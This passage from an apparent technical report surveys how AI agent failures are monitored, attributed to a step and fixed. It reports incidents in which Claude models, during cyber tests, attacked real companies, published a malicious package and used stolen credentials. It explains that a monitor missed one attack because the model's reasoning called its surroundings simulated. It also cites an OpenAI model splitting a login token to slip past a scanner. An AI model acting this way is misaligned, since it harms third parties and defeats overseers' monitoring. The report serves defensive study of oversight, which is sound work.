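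The severity judgment is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out without running. An operator who wants to know whether the monitor would catch a dangerous command should still count this as a serious miss.

### How the Anthropic incidents came to light

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, built by the same outside partner, in which the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

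| Model | What it did | Runs | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data | 4 | Search of 141,006 runs in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | 1 | Same search |
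| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 1 | Same search |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems in January | 1 | While collecting records for an outside investigator in August |

No live monitor caught any of the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began its search on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, and it found the first three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry of Python software, had automatically removed the malicious package, but this did not alert Anthropic.

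Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the incidents, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of including none of them. The July search succeeded because Anthropic knew to look for signs that a supposedly isolated model had reached the internet.

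Even so, the search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic explains in a September assessment that the AI agent it used to find the relevant records had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first filtered them for public internet addresses and similar signs, then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

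Finding all four known incidents supports only the claim that recall is above 47%, and Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind. The search also covers only harm that leaves signs of internet access. Within that limit, its size makes it much stronger evidence than the first search.

### Whether existing monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic then ran several of its monitors on the records of the three July incidents. These included its offline monitor, which reviews internal agent runs after they happen, and the auto-mode classifier from its coding product, which checks each action before it takes effect.

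| Model under test | Actions flagged by the offline monitor | Actions blocked by the auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged only where the model admitted harm | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerns Anthropic most. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as allowed. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

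The internal research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor did not react to the model's actions alone, only to its written reasoning that it had harmed a real system. Hiding the reasoning would therefore fix one miss and cause another. An operator could score each run with and without the reasoning and raise an alert if either score is high, though this would take more compute and add false alarms.

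Anthropic also tested classifiers meant to stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident. But these classifiers would also stop a legitimate security test almost immediately, since its instructions describe an attack, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. Their high recall on these incidents is therefore little evidence that a monitor could distinguish the incidents from thousands of authorized exercises.

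After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behavior in these incidents, but because it was built in response to them, they are a weak test of how well it would catch new ones. Blocking is faster than waiting for a person to respond. The malicious package was publicly available for less than an hour. Under OpenAI's procedure, an alert may take 30 minutes and the decision to pause another 30, so the package could have caused damage before anyone stopped the agent.

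### Logs, labels, drift and reviewers' time

The audit procedure assumes that the operator has a complete list of runs, can tell which ones failed and has people to read them. In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggle with all three. The report draws on workshops and 87 papers, so it shows which problems people encounter but doesn't measure how common they are.

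Fragmented logs are a problem because agents often work across several computers and services that keep separate records. Outside applications may share no records, and employees may use AI tools through personal accounts. A random sample can include only runs that appear on the list, and Anthropic's fourth incident shows what can happen in runs that are missing from it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's regular monitoring does not cover all use of agents, and there are simple ways to disable it.

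Correct labels may be late, expensive or unavailable. An auditor may not be able to tell whether a refund was justified until the customer complains months later. Asking users only partly solves the problem. One workshop participant warned Rao and colleagues that most people ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users respond. Such answers can reveal individual failures, but they cannot replace a random sample.

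Audits also take reviewers' time away from alerts. At Anthropic, automatic filters reduce the alerts to about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. The operator in the earlier example had time for 5,700 reviews a year. An audit of 3,000 unflagged runs would leave time for only 2,700 alerts, and probably fewer, because a reviewer takes longer to search a whole run than to check a step the monitor flagged.

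Drift limits how long the results remain valid. Suppose the operator spreads the 3,000 audits over a year but updates the agent every three months. Each version completes 250,000 runs, of which reviewers audit 750 and find no failures. The upper bound on that version's rate of missed failures is 0.4%, or 1,000 missed failures. With 25 confirmed failures among its alerts, the lowest plausible recall is about 2%, down from 9% for the year as a whole. The operator can combine the four audits only by assuming that the updates did not change how often the monitor misses failures. Repeating the same set of planted failures after each update is an easy way to check that assumption, at least for the kinds of failure in the set.

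## Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a failed run or, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. It begins once a monitor or an audit has found the failed run. An early error may become visible only many steps later, and correcting the step where it becomes visible leaves the cause in place.

Benchmarks usually count an answer as right only if it names the exact step that the benchmark's makers recorded as the cause. On hand-labeled failures, the best methods of 2026 name that step about a third to half of the time. In several studies from October 2026, researchers question what these scores measure. Researchers also disagree about whether most failures have a single cause.

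### How researchers set the gold step

The most obvious way to find the step that caused a failure is to have people read the run. For *Fine-MFA* (2026), two annotators independently labeled 270 real failures by agents that operate a computer through its screen or act in a simulated physical environment. A model helped compare their labels with the records, and people settled the differences. Reading runs this way is slow because the median computer-use run had 167 steps, and 145 of the 270 failures required images as well as text to diagnose.

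Inserting a known error into a run takes less work than searching a failed run for the cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the opening steps of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and lets the agent continue. The injected step is labeled as the cause of the failure. The benchmark has 12,326 failures labeled this way.

Huo and colleagues ask at what point a failure became inevitable. For a natural failure, researchers can test this by restoring the environment to an intermediate step and restarting from there, but they differ on what the restart should establish:

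- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a common definition: the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have led to success.
- *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* looks for the earliest action after which even the reference solution can no longer produce the right final state.
- Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure how likely the same agent is to succeed from each point, and call the step with the largest drop decisive.

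An invented example shows how the definitions differ. A coding agent solves a task in half of its attempts. Engineers take one failed run, restart the agent many times after each step, and record how often it succeeds.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 45% | 10% |
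| 3 | Adopts a wrong explanation of the bug | 15% | 60% |
| 4 | Runs a test, which fails | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | Uses up its remaining steps on that explanation | 0% | 30% |

Step 3 has the largest drop. Someone reading the transcript might well name step 4, where the first error message appears. The run has no decisive step by the test in *Structural Baselines*, because the reference fix would still work after step 5.

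The difference is just as large in real data. On coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Shen and colleagues found a point of no return in all 47 failed runs they studied, meaning a step from which the agent's chance of success stayed below 15% with 95% confidence. On the same benchmark, Naagarajan and Streif found that the reference repair had stopped working in only 7.6% of 198 failures, though this rises to 52.4% with a test that checks only whether the reference patch still applies to the agent's edited files. The two studies used different agents, and Shen and colleagues asked whether the same agent would still have succeeded, while Naagarajan and Streif asked whether anyone could have.

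Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run to measure the chance of success, and they could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs exactly. This method is far too expensive for minor failures such as misfiled support tickets, but it may be worth the money for a critical failure if the operator has a copy of the environment where the agent can safely repeat its actions.

### Asking a judge to read the run

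Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, set the pattern for much of this research. It contains 126 failed runs by automatically generated teams of agents, about 9 steps long on average, and 58 by hand-built teams, about 52 steps long. A language-model judge can search such a run in three ways:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole run and names a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the run one step at a time and decides whether the newest step is the mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
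- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats the question for that half until one step remains.

Reading the whole run at once takes one call, but the judge has to find one step in a long text. A step-by-step search ends at the first false alarm. If the mistake is at step 20 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has only a 38% chance of reaching the mistake. Binary search needs about six calls for a 52-step run, and every answer has to be right. A judge that picks the correct half 80% of the time would find the correct step in 26% of runs.

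The 2025 scores were low, even though the judges received the correct answer to the task. Judges that read the whole run at once found the gold step in 12.5% of runs by automatically generated teams and 5.3% of runs by hand-built teams. Judges that read step by step found it in 25.5% and 7.0%, respectively.

### Other ways to locate the error

Spectrum analysis, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary software, compares failed runs with successful ones. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, cites a 2025 paper that applies it to teams of agents. The operator repeats a task and counts how often each agent takes part in failures and successes. One common formula for suspicion is

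suspicion = f / √(F × (f + s))

Here F is the number of failed runs, and f and s are the numbers of failed and successful runs in which the agent took part. Suppose a team attempts a task ten times and fails four times:

| Agent | Failed runs | Successful runs | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searcher | 4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Planner | 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Calculator | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

The web searcher ranks highest, but an agent that the team calls only after something has gone wrong would also rank high, even though it didn't cause the failure. The method also needs several failures of the same task, so it is of little use for a critical failure that has happened only once.

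*AgenTracer* (2026) trains a specialist model with 8 billion parameters to find the step that caused a failure. It creates training examples by replaying failed runs with corrections and by injecting faults into successful ones. In Who&When's runs by automatically generated teams of agents, the model found the labeled step 37.3% of the time, or 42.9% when it also received the task's answer. In runs by hand-built teams, it found the step 20.7% of the time. On this benchmark it beat much larger general models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 percentage points.

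Another approach is to write down what each step should achieve and check whether it did. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) applies this to workflows whose steps a developer has connected in advance. A language model writes checks for each step. For a step that generates a travel itinerary, the checks might require that the itinerary is not empty, that the step runs after the one that collects travel information, and that the total cost stays within the user's budget. Software then evaluates the checks and gives a higher suspicion score to steps that violate more of them. Early steps get extra suspicion because their errors can spread. The method improved attribution accuracy by 4.8% to 33.1% over the methods it was compared with. The extra weight on early steps makes sense, but part of the accuracy could come from favoring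 those steps rather than from the checks.

An engineer can also test a suspected step by changing it and rerunning the agent from there, as a method called DoVer does. One successful rerun is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded without the change. Shen and colleagues, for example, chose tasks that their agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so starting again would succeed 25% to 75% of the time. The engineer therefore needs to compare several reruns with the change to several without it.

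ReCast passes the failed run through Qwen3.5-27B and averages the model's activations over each action the agent took. It then records the pattern of these averages and their difference from the average step in successful runs. A small network processes all the steps together and scores each one, and ReCast picks the highest-scoring step as the cause of the failure. Jin and colleagues trained this network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs.

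### Scores in late 2026

Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods on four benchmarks. TraceElephant has fuller records of each run than Who&When, and AFTraj-2K includes both natural and planted failures. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method identified the exact gold step.

| Method | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-built teams | TraceElephant (two teams) | AFTraj-2K | Who&When Pro |
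|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the first step | 16.1 | 1.7 | 7.1 and 6.7 | 0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4 | 18.4 | 14.9 and 8.2 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 29.4 and 15.9 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| CHIEF, which traces dependencies between steps | 39.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 and 25.2 | – | – |
| ASCon, a trained model of steps and agents | 26.3 | 21.8 | 31.0 and 25.9 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
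| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 and 27.0 | 84.1 | 91.4 |

Yeh and colleagues' method, which learns how activations change over successful runs, found only 9.7% and 5.2% of the gold steps on Who&When. On the runs by generated teams, it did worse than always naming the first step.

Large general models now do about as well as the specialists on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted several recent models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the gold step in 33 of 63 runs by generated teams (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 11 of 28 runs by hand-built teams (39.3%). With only 28 runs, the second rate could plausibly be from 24% to 58%.

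ReCast scored 84% and 91% on benchmarks it had also trained on, though the training and test runs were separate. Its accuracy was between 27% and 45% on Who&When and TraceElephant, for which it had trained on other data. An operator whose agent is unlike the training data should expect accuracy closer to the lower range.

### A rule that always names the last step

Naagarajan and Streif tested attribution on failed runs from SILENT-Bench, the set of airline and retail runs they also used to test their activation detector. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was correct 67% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B on airline tasks, 88% for Llama-3.1-8B on airline tasks and 96% for Llama-3.1-8B on retail tasks. This rule beat every method they tried on these runs, including a GPT-4o judge.

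The rule does so well because of how the benchmark labels failures. Most of these failures are omissions, so no action has put the goal out of reach. The benchmark still needs a gold step, so by convention it uses the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Finding the step is also trivial in 14 of the 34 failed airline runs by the smaller model, because those runs had only one step.

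Much of the judges' apparent error was a disagreement about which step counts as decisive. In 18 of the 32 longer runs by the 70B model, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps, apparently looking for an early root cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the give-up point counts as decisive, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger model's.

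In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could verify a decisive step in only 66, or 11.1%. The share depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks, while runs by GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench reached 63.3% for retail and 87.4% for telecom support. On 38 failures with a verified step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. (Random guessing does well there because the runs are short.)

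Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best positional rule instead of its raw accuracy:

1. Calculate how often the gold step is the first, the middle or the last step of a run.
2. Choose the best of these rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits and average the results.
3. Subtract that accuracy from the method's accuracy.
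4. Calculate an uncertainty interval and give credit only if the gain is clearly above zero.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 failed runs. In one half, the rule "always last" is right most often, so it becomes the reference. In the other half, the rule is right in 55 of 100 runs and the method under test is right in 61, a gain of 6 points. If only the method is right in 18 runs and only the rule is right in 12, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +17 points. Because this interval includes zero, the method's 61% accuracy may reflect no skill at reading runs.

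Some systems with published results on Who&When still show a clear gain after the correction. The best positional rule for runs by generated teams is to always pick the first step, which is right 15.9% of the time. For runs by hand-built teams, the best rule is to always pick the last step, which is right 12.1% of the time.

| System | Generated teams | Gain in points | Hand-built teams | Gain in points |
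|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7, clear | 27.6% | +15.5, clear |
| AgenTracer, given the task's answer | 42.9% | +27.0, clear | – | – |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2, clear | 17.2% | +5.1, unclear |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | +21.4, clear | 20.7% | +8.6, unclear |
| CHIEF | – | – | 29.3% | +17.2, clear |
| Best result in the original 2025 study | 25.4% | +9.5, unclear | 8.6% | −3.4, unclear |

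A tougher baseline is to always name the second step, which is right in 26.0% of the runs by generated teams and beats the best result of 2025. RAFFLES still beats this baseline by about 26 points and ReCast by about 19, so the recent progress on Who&When is real. None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves showed a clear gain on agent runs, although two judges did on mathematical solutions with a wrong step.

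### Clues in planted errors

A step's wording can be a shortcut too, as well as its position. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the planted errors in Who&When Pro can often be identified from the text of the step alone. A simple word-based classifier, trained to score each step without seeing any other, picked the planted step in all 311 runs by an agent that plays text games. In 3,276 runs by another agent, it picked the right step 95.2% of the time from the reasoning text alone. GPT-4.1, given complete runs of the text-game agent, picked the right step 58.8% of the time.

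One of those errors shows why this is suspicious. The agent declares that a book is ready to put in its place, although an earlier step had shown that the book wasn't there. Understanding the mistake requires comparing the two steps, which the classifier cannot do. The positional correction wouldn't expose the problem either, because a rule that named the last or second-to-last step was right only twice among the text-game runs. Correcting for it would barely lower the classifier's score.

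A second clue in the text-game runs is that the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error in 310 of the 311, because of how the benchmark resumes the run. Xu and Gao trained two open models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

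On AFTraj, a similar one-step classifier and GPT-4.1 both found 50.3% of the gold steps, but in different runs. The classifier found 65.7% of planted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this contrast, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from agent tasks. Even so, two thirds of the test failures are planted, which favors methods that recognize signs of planting. ReCast trained on both AFTraj and Who&When Pro, so its high scores on them could partly come from recognizing such signs, but nobody has tested this.

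### Whether a failure has a single cause

A benchmark that labels one step per run as the correct answer relies on the assumption that the failure has one cause. Taking the earliest qualifying step ensures a unique answer, but that answer may not be informative. In TRAIL, whose annotators marked every error they found, 81.1% of 143 traces contain more than one error, with an average of four.

Critics of labelling a single step as the cause argue that agents depend on one another, so different analysts can reasonably blame different steps. Suppose a planner asks for "recent sales", a searcher returns figures for the wrong year, and a checker approves them without reading them. A clearer request, a more careful search or a proper check would have prevented the failure. The step that counts as the cause depends partly on which one the operator can change.

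Shen and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total drop in the chance of success, and erosion otherwise. They asked four judges to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs and got 162 labels, 109 on runs with erosion and 53 on runs with a cliff. For erosion, a list of steps with each one's share of the drop, as in the coding example, describes the failure better than a single step can.

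The judges also often disagreed with one another. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked the same step in 21 of 57 runs (the 47 failures and 10 successful runs included as a check). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, gave the same answer for 15 of 30 failures.

The labels also did not match the measured drops. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers, which included answers of "no mistake", named the decisive step. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 distinct steps the judges marked. That figure probably overstates the problem, because each measurement could rest on as few as 16 restarts before the step and 16 after it. About a third of such tests would miss a real drop from 55% to 45%. But restarting the agent at a step a judge had marked also did not improve its results,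 whereas restarting at the point chosen from the measured curve raised expected success from 44% to 57%.

A ranked list of likely steps partly solves this problem. In TraceElephant's runs by Captain-Agent, ReCast ranked the step labeled as the cause of the failure first 36% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time. However, these runs are so short that five random guesses could include that step up to about 63% of the time. A reliable list of five would save a reviewer far more work in a run of 167 steps.

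### Whether models hold the answer without stating it

Zheng and colleagues asked whether judges fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it when they answer. For each of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of each step to score how likely that step is to be the gold one.

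They also tried to improve the model's own answer with a method they call grafting. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to draw on, tend to focus on the gold step. Others strongly influence the step number the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among up to five heads of the first kind and adds the result to the output of the second kind. The researchers chose the heads using labeled runs, but the method needs no label for a new run.

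| Model | Best prompt | Grafting | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, generated teams | 14.3% | 30.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hand-built teams | 7.1% | 10.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, generated teams | 22.2% | 34.9% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hand-built teams | 7.1% | 25.0% | 28.6% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failed step than their answers show. But the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on labeled Who&When runs, while the prompted model was not. The probe could have learned where the steps labeled as causing the failure usually occur or how they are usually worded, and the study doesn't check this with a positional rule or a word-based classifier. For generated teams, every prompted score in the table is below the 26% scored by always naming the second step.

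ReCast's results are somewhat stronger evidence, because its network learned from a different collection of runs. Qwen3.5-27B, prompted step by step, found 32.3% of the gold steps for generated teams and 17.2% for hand-built ones, while the network that reads the same model's activations found 45.4% and 33.3%. Even this gap may not reflect hidden knowledge about the failure, since training also teaches the network what annotators count as a cause. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on SILENT-Bench more than doubled when its prompt explained the labeling convention. For an operator with a capable model, giving it a precise definition of the step to look for is the easier thing to try first.

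## Turning diagnoses into prevention

Once engineers know which step caused a failure, they can usually try several ways to prevent it from happening again. Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket asks for a later flight, and the airline's AI agent looks up the reservation and changes the flight without upgrading the cabin, which breaks the airline's policy. The diagnosis is that the agent had read the policy and the fare class but did not apply the rule. The engineers could intervene in six places.

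| Remedy | Change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the agent to check the fare class before every flight change | The agent can overlook this instruction too |
| Tool output | The reservation lookup also returns "flights: fixed; cabin: changeable" | The agent can ignore the note |
| Tool | The booking tool rejects flight changes in basic economy | Developers have to write an unclear policy as exact code |
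| Workflow | A separate step decides whether the change is allowed before the agent can book | Every booking takes longer, and the new step can also be wrong |
| Permissions | The agent can draft changes but not make them | Employees have to carry out every change |
| Check before the action | Software holds the change until a judge or a person approves it | Delays, and some legitimate changes blocked |

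Song and colleagues found that models applied the airline's rules correctly when shown a rule on its own, but made mistakes when they also had to handle a long conversation and many tool outputs. A longer prompt may therefore not fix this failure, because it gives the model even more text to handle.

A booking tool can reject the change regardless of what the agent concludes, but its developers have to decide what the policy means. If the tool checks the fare the customer originally bought, it blocks the reference solution to the rebooking task from the first section. If it checks the current cabin, it allows an upgrade followed by a flight change, which the answer key for a similar task forbids. Withdrawing the tool would go too far because it would also block cabin changes, which the policy allows.

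### Which diagnosis points to which remedy

Song and colleagues changed only the tools, not the agent or its model. Ma and colleagues repaired workflows whose steps a developer had connected in advance, matching 16 root causes with seven repair strategies. Together, the two studies cover most of the common diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only part of the data | The tool reports how many records exist and how many it has returned | Song and colleagues |
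| The agent loses track of where it is | The tool confirms the new folder after every move and lists its contents | Same |
| The agent miscalculates from a tool's output | The tool also returns the sorted list or the total | Same |
| The agent does something forbidden | The tool checks the rule and rejects the action | Same |
| The agent refuses something allowed | The tool's output states what the rules allow | Same |
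| The agent runs out of turns or tokens | The tool also carries out the likely next lookup or calculation | Same |
| The prompt omits a requirement | Add the requirement to the prompt | Ma and colleagues |
| One step's output has the wrong format for the next | Validate the format between the steps | Same |
| Steps loop or run in the wrong order | Restructure the workflow | Same |
| The model lacks the necessary knowledge | Use a more capable model or give it a source | Same |
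| An outside service is unavailable | Retry | Same |

Ma and colleagues tested how much this matching helps. Their system, FlowFixer, repaired 71.3% of 443 failed workflow runs. The rate fell to 60.2% without the list that links causes to repairs, and to 53.5% without the list of root causes. The language model that writes the repairs can evidently find many of them unaided, but it repairs more runs when it is given the kind of failure.

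### How well the remedies worked

In November 2026 Google released AQuA (Ambient Quality Agent), open-source software that looks for recurring failures in live agent sessions and investigates their causes in the agent's source code. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) reports that developers changed an agent's prompts and replayed 32 sessions. Sessions in which the agent bypassed seat selection fell from 15 to 2, and those in which it left out a dietary preference fell from 7 to 0. If the sessions are independent, the drop in bypasses is too large to be luck. With zero omissions in 32 sessions, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 9%. Both results come from replayed sessions, so they are much weaker evidence of how the agent would serve new customers, who may phrase their requests differently.

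Song and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks. They designed their changes after studying the failures in 30 tasks per benchmark and kept the other 20 for the final test. Success rates rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on the tasks they had studied and 7.0 points on the new ones. Measuring only the studied tasks would have overstated the benefit by more than half. The changes also made GPT-4.1 about 17% cheaper to run on average, although the medical tasks cost around 30% more because agents now read the complete records.

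The results for the airline are less encouraging for the failure at the start of this section. These are the counts for GPT-4.1 on the 30 tasks that Song and colleagues had studied:

| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violation (forbidden action or wrong refusal) | 3 | 3 |
| Error in processing a tool's output | 5 | 2 |
| Missing data | 2 | 0 |
| User's instructions not followed | 0 | 2 |
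| Out of turns or tokens | 2 | 2 |
| All | 12 | 9 |

Rule violations did not fall, even though the tools now checked the rules. Three cases are too few to show much about whether such checks work, and the count combines forbidden changes with wrong refusals. Song and colleagues believe that earlier errors had been hiding the two new instruction failures. The fixes could also have caused them, and one run per task is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

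FlowFixer's 71.3% comes from a weaker test. The system accepts a repair if the changed workflow "executes successfully" on the original inputs, so the test covers only the failure that prompted the repair. A silent failure could also pass if nobody checks the output. Chance can also raise the score, because if a workflow fails in half of its attempts, rerunning its failed cases without changing anything will "repair" about half of them. The other methods in the comparison had the same advantage, so FlowFixer's lead of 12 to 28 points over them is more informative than the 71.3%.

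Cemri and Pan used their MAST classes to improve two multi-agent systems. For each system, they tried clearer prompts and then a different arrangement of agents, and ran the benchmark tasks again. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* gives the results for two benchmarks:

| System and benchmark | Original | Better prompts | Better structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
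| ChatDev, programming (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so ChatDev's gains there amount to about one more solved problem in one case and three in the other. On another programming benchmark, which had supplied the ChatDev traces for MAST, its success rate rose from 25% by as much as 15.6 points. All of these results came from new runs, but the larger gains were on the benchmarks that had supplied the failures. ChatDev also had much less room to improve on HumanEval. Cemri and Pan concluded that simple fixes are not enough.

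Changes to a system's structure can also make it worse. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) used an automated search to find fixes for the failures in MAST. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 40% to 47% with better handling of context, and to 53% with new verification steps. When the search could also change the number and types of agents, it produced a version without verification, and success fell to 30%.

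### Rollback and retry

These remedies all apply to future runs, but software can sometimes also rescue the run that is failing. Huo and colleagues recommend trying this before handing the task to a person, for example by asking the agent to reflect on its error or by restarting it from the faulty step with corrected information. Restarting requires rolling back the environment, as proposed for the TrajAD verifier.

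The corrected information matters when the error is systematic. An agent that misreads the policy in one attempt out of five will probably get it right on a retry, but one that misreads it every time will repeat the mistake unless it is given the corrected information.

Rollback can restore only what the operator controls, so it cannot undo sent e-mails or completed payments. Even in the airline's own database, restoring yesterday's copy to undo one wrong deletion would also erase every booking other customers have made since. Where rollback is impossible, the operator can only compensate, for example by sending a correction.

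A retry can also cause damage. If the payment system issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error and may issue the refund again. Developers prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number.

They can also keep rollback possible for longer by holding e-mails and payments in a queue. The state judges described earlier took 91 to 148 seconds to examine a run, so a three-minute delay would let such a judge finish before anything leaves the company.

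### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Blocking a flagged action prevents all of the harm but also interrupts legitimate work. Reviewing the action later avoids the interruption, but may come too late. Suppose the airline agent changes 100,000 flights a year, and 100 of those changes are forbidden and lose the airline $300 each. A detector catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the legitimate changes, for a total of 1,089 alerts. Each blocked change costs $20, because an employee has to take over while the customer waits, and each later review costs $5. When a later review finds a forbidden change, the airline can recover 80% of the loss.

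| | Block before the change | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented or recovered | $27,000 | $21,600 |
| Cost of handling 1,089 alerts | $21,780 | $5,445 |
| Net benefit | $5,220 | $16,155 |
| Net benefit if nothing is recoverable | $5,220 | −$5,445 |

Review is better here because the airline can reverse most of the changes. Blocking would be better if a review recovered less than about 40% of the loss. In the million-run example, where each wrongly deleted account costs $20,000, blocking is clearly worthwhile because handling all 10,089 alerts at $20 each would cost about $202,000 and prevent $1.8 million of harm.

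The $20 is an average, and some wrongly blocked runs cost far more. A customer whose flight leaves in an hour may miss it. A blocked agent may also look for another way to reach its goal, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split a login token to get past a scanner.

Huo and colleagues advise sorting an agent's decisions in advance into three groups, based on whether they need review before execution, after execution or not at all. For the airline, large refunds could go in the first group, flight changes in the second and lookups in the third.

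### From a failure to a regression test

A regression test checks that a failure the team has already fixed does not return. Huo and colleagues note that developers often inspect traces while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automated tests. For the forbidden flight change, the conversion could go like this:

1. Save the customer's request and a copy of the database from before the run, and replace personal data.
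2. Write a check of the final state: the reservation must still have its original flight. The agent's wording may vary.
3. Add variants, such as other routes and ways of asking.
4. Add the opposite case, a customer whose flight the agent should change. Otherwise an agent that refuses everyone would pass.
5. Run the tests several times on the old version and the new one.
6. Repeat them whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

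If the fix is a rule inside the booking tool, the team can also test the tool without the agent by submitting a forbidden change and confirming that the tool rejects it. One run per case is enough because conventional software gives the same answer every time. A fix in the prompt has to be tested by running the agent repeatedly.

The check in the second step should not rely on what the agent claims. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a measure of task success that uses both observable outcomes and confirmations in the agent's responses, and a false report of a refund would be such a confirmation.

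Adding one test per failure is also not enough to show that a fix broke nothing else. Google Cloud warns that a prompt change that fixes one hallucination can cause two more, and suggests testing on 50 to 10,000 inputs before release.

### How many runs it takes to show that a fix worked

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fix becomes credible once the unchanged agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

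| Failure rate before the fix | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

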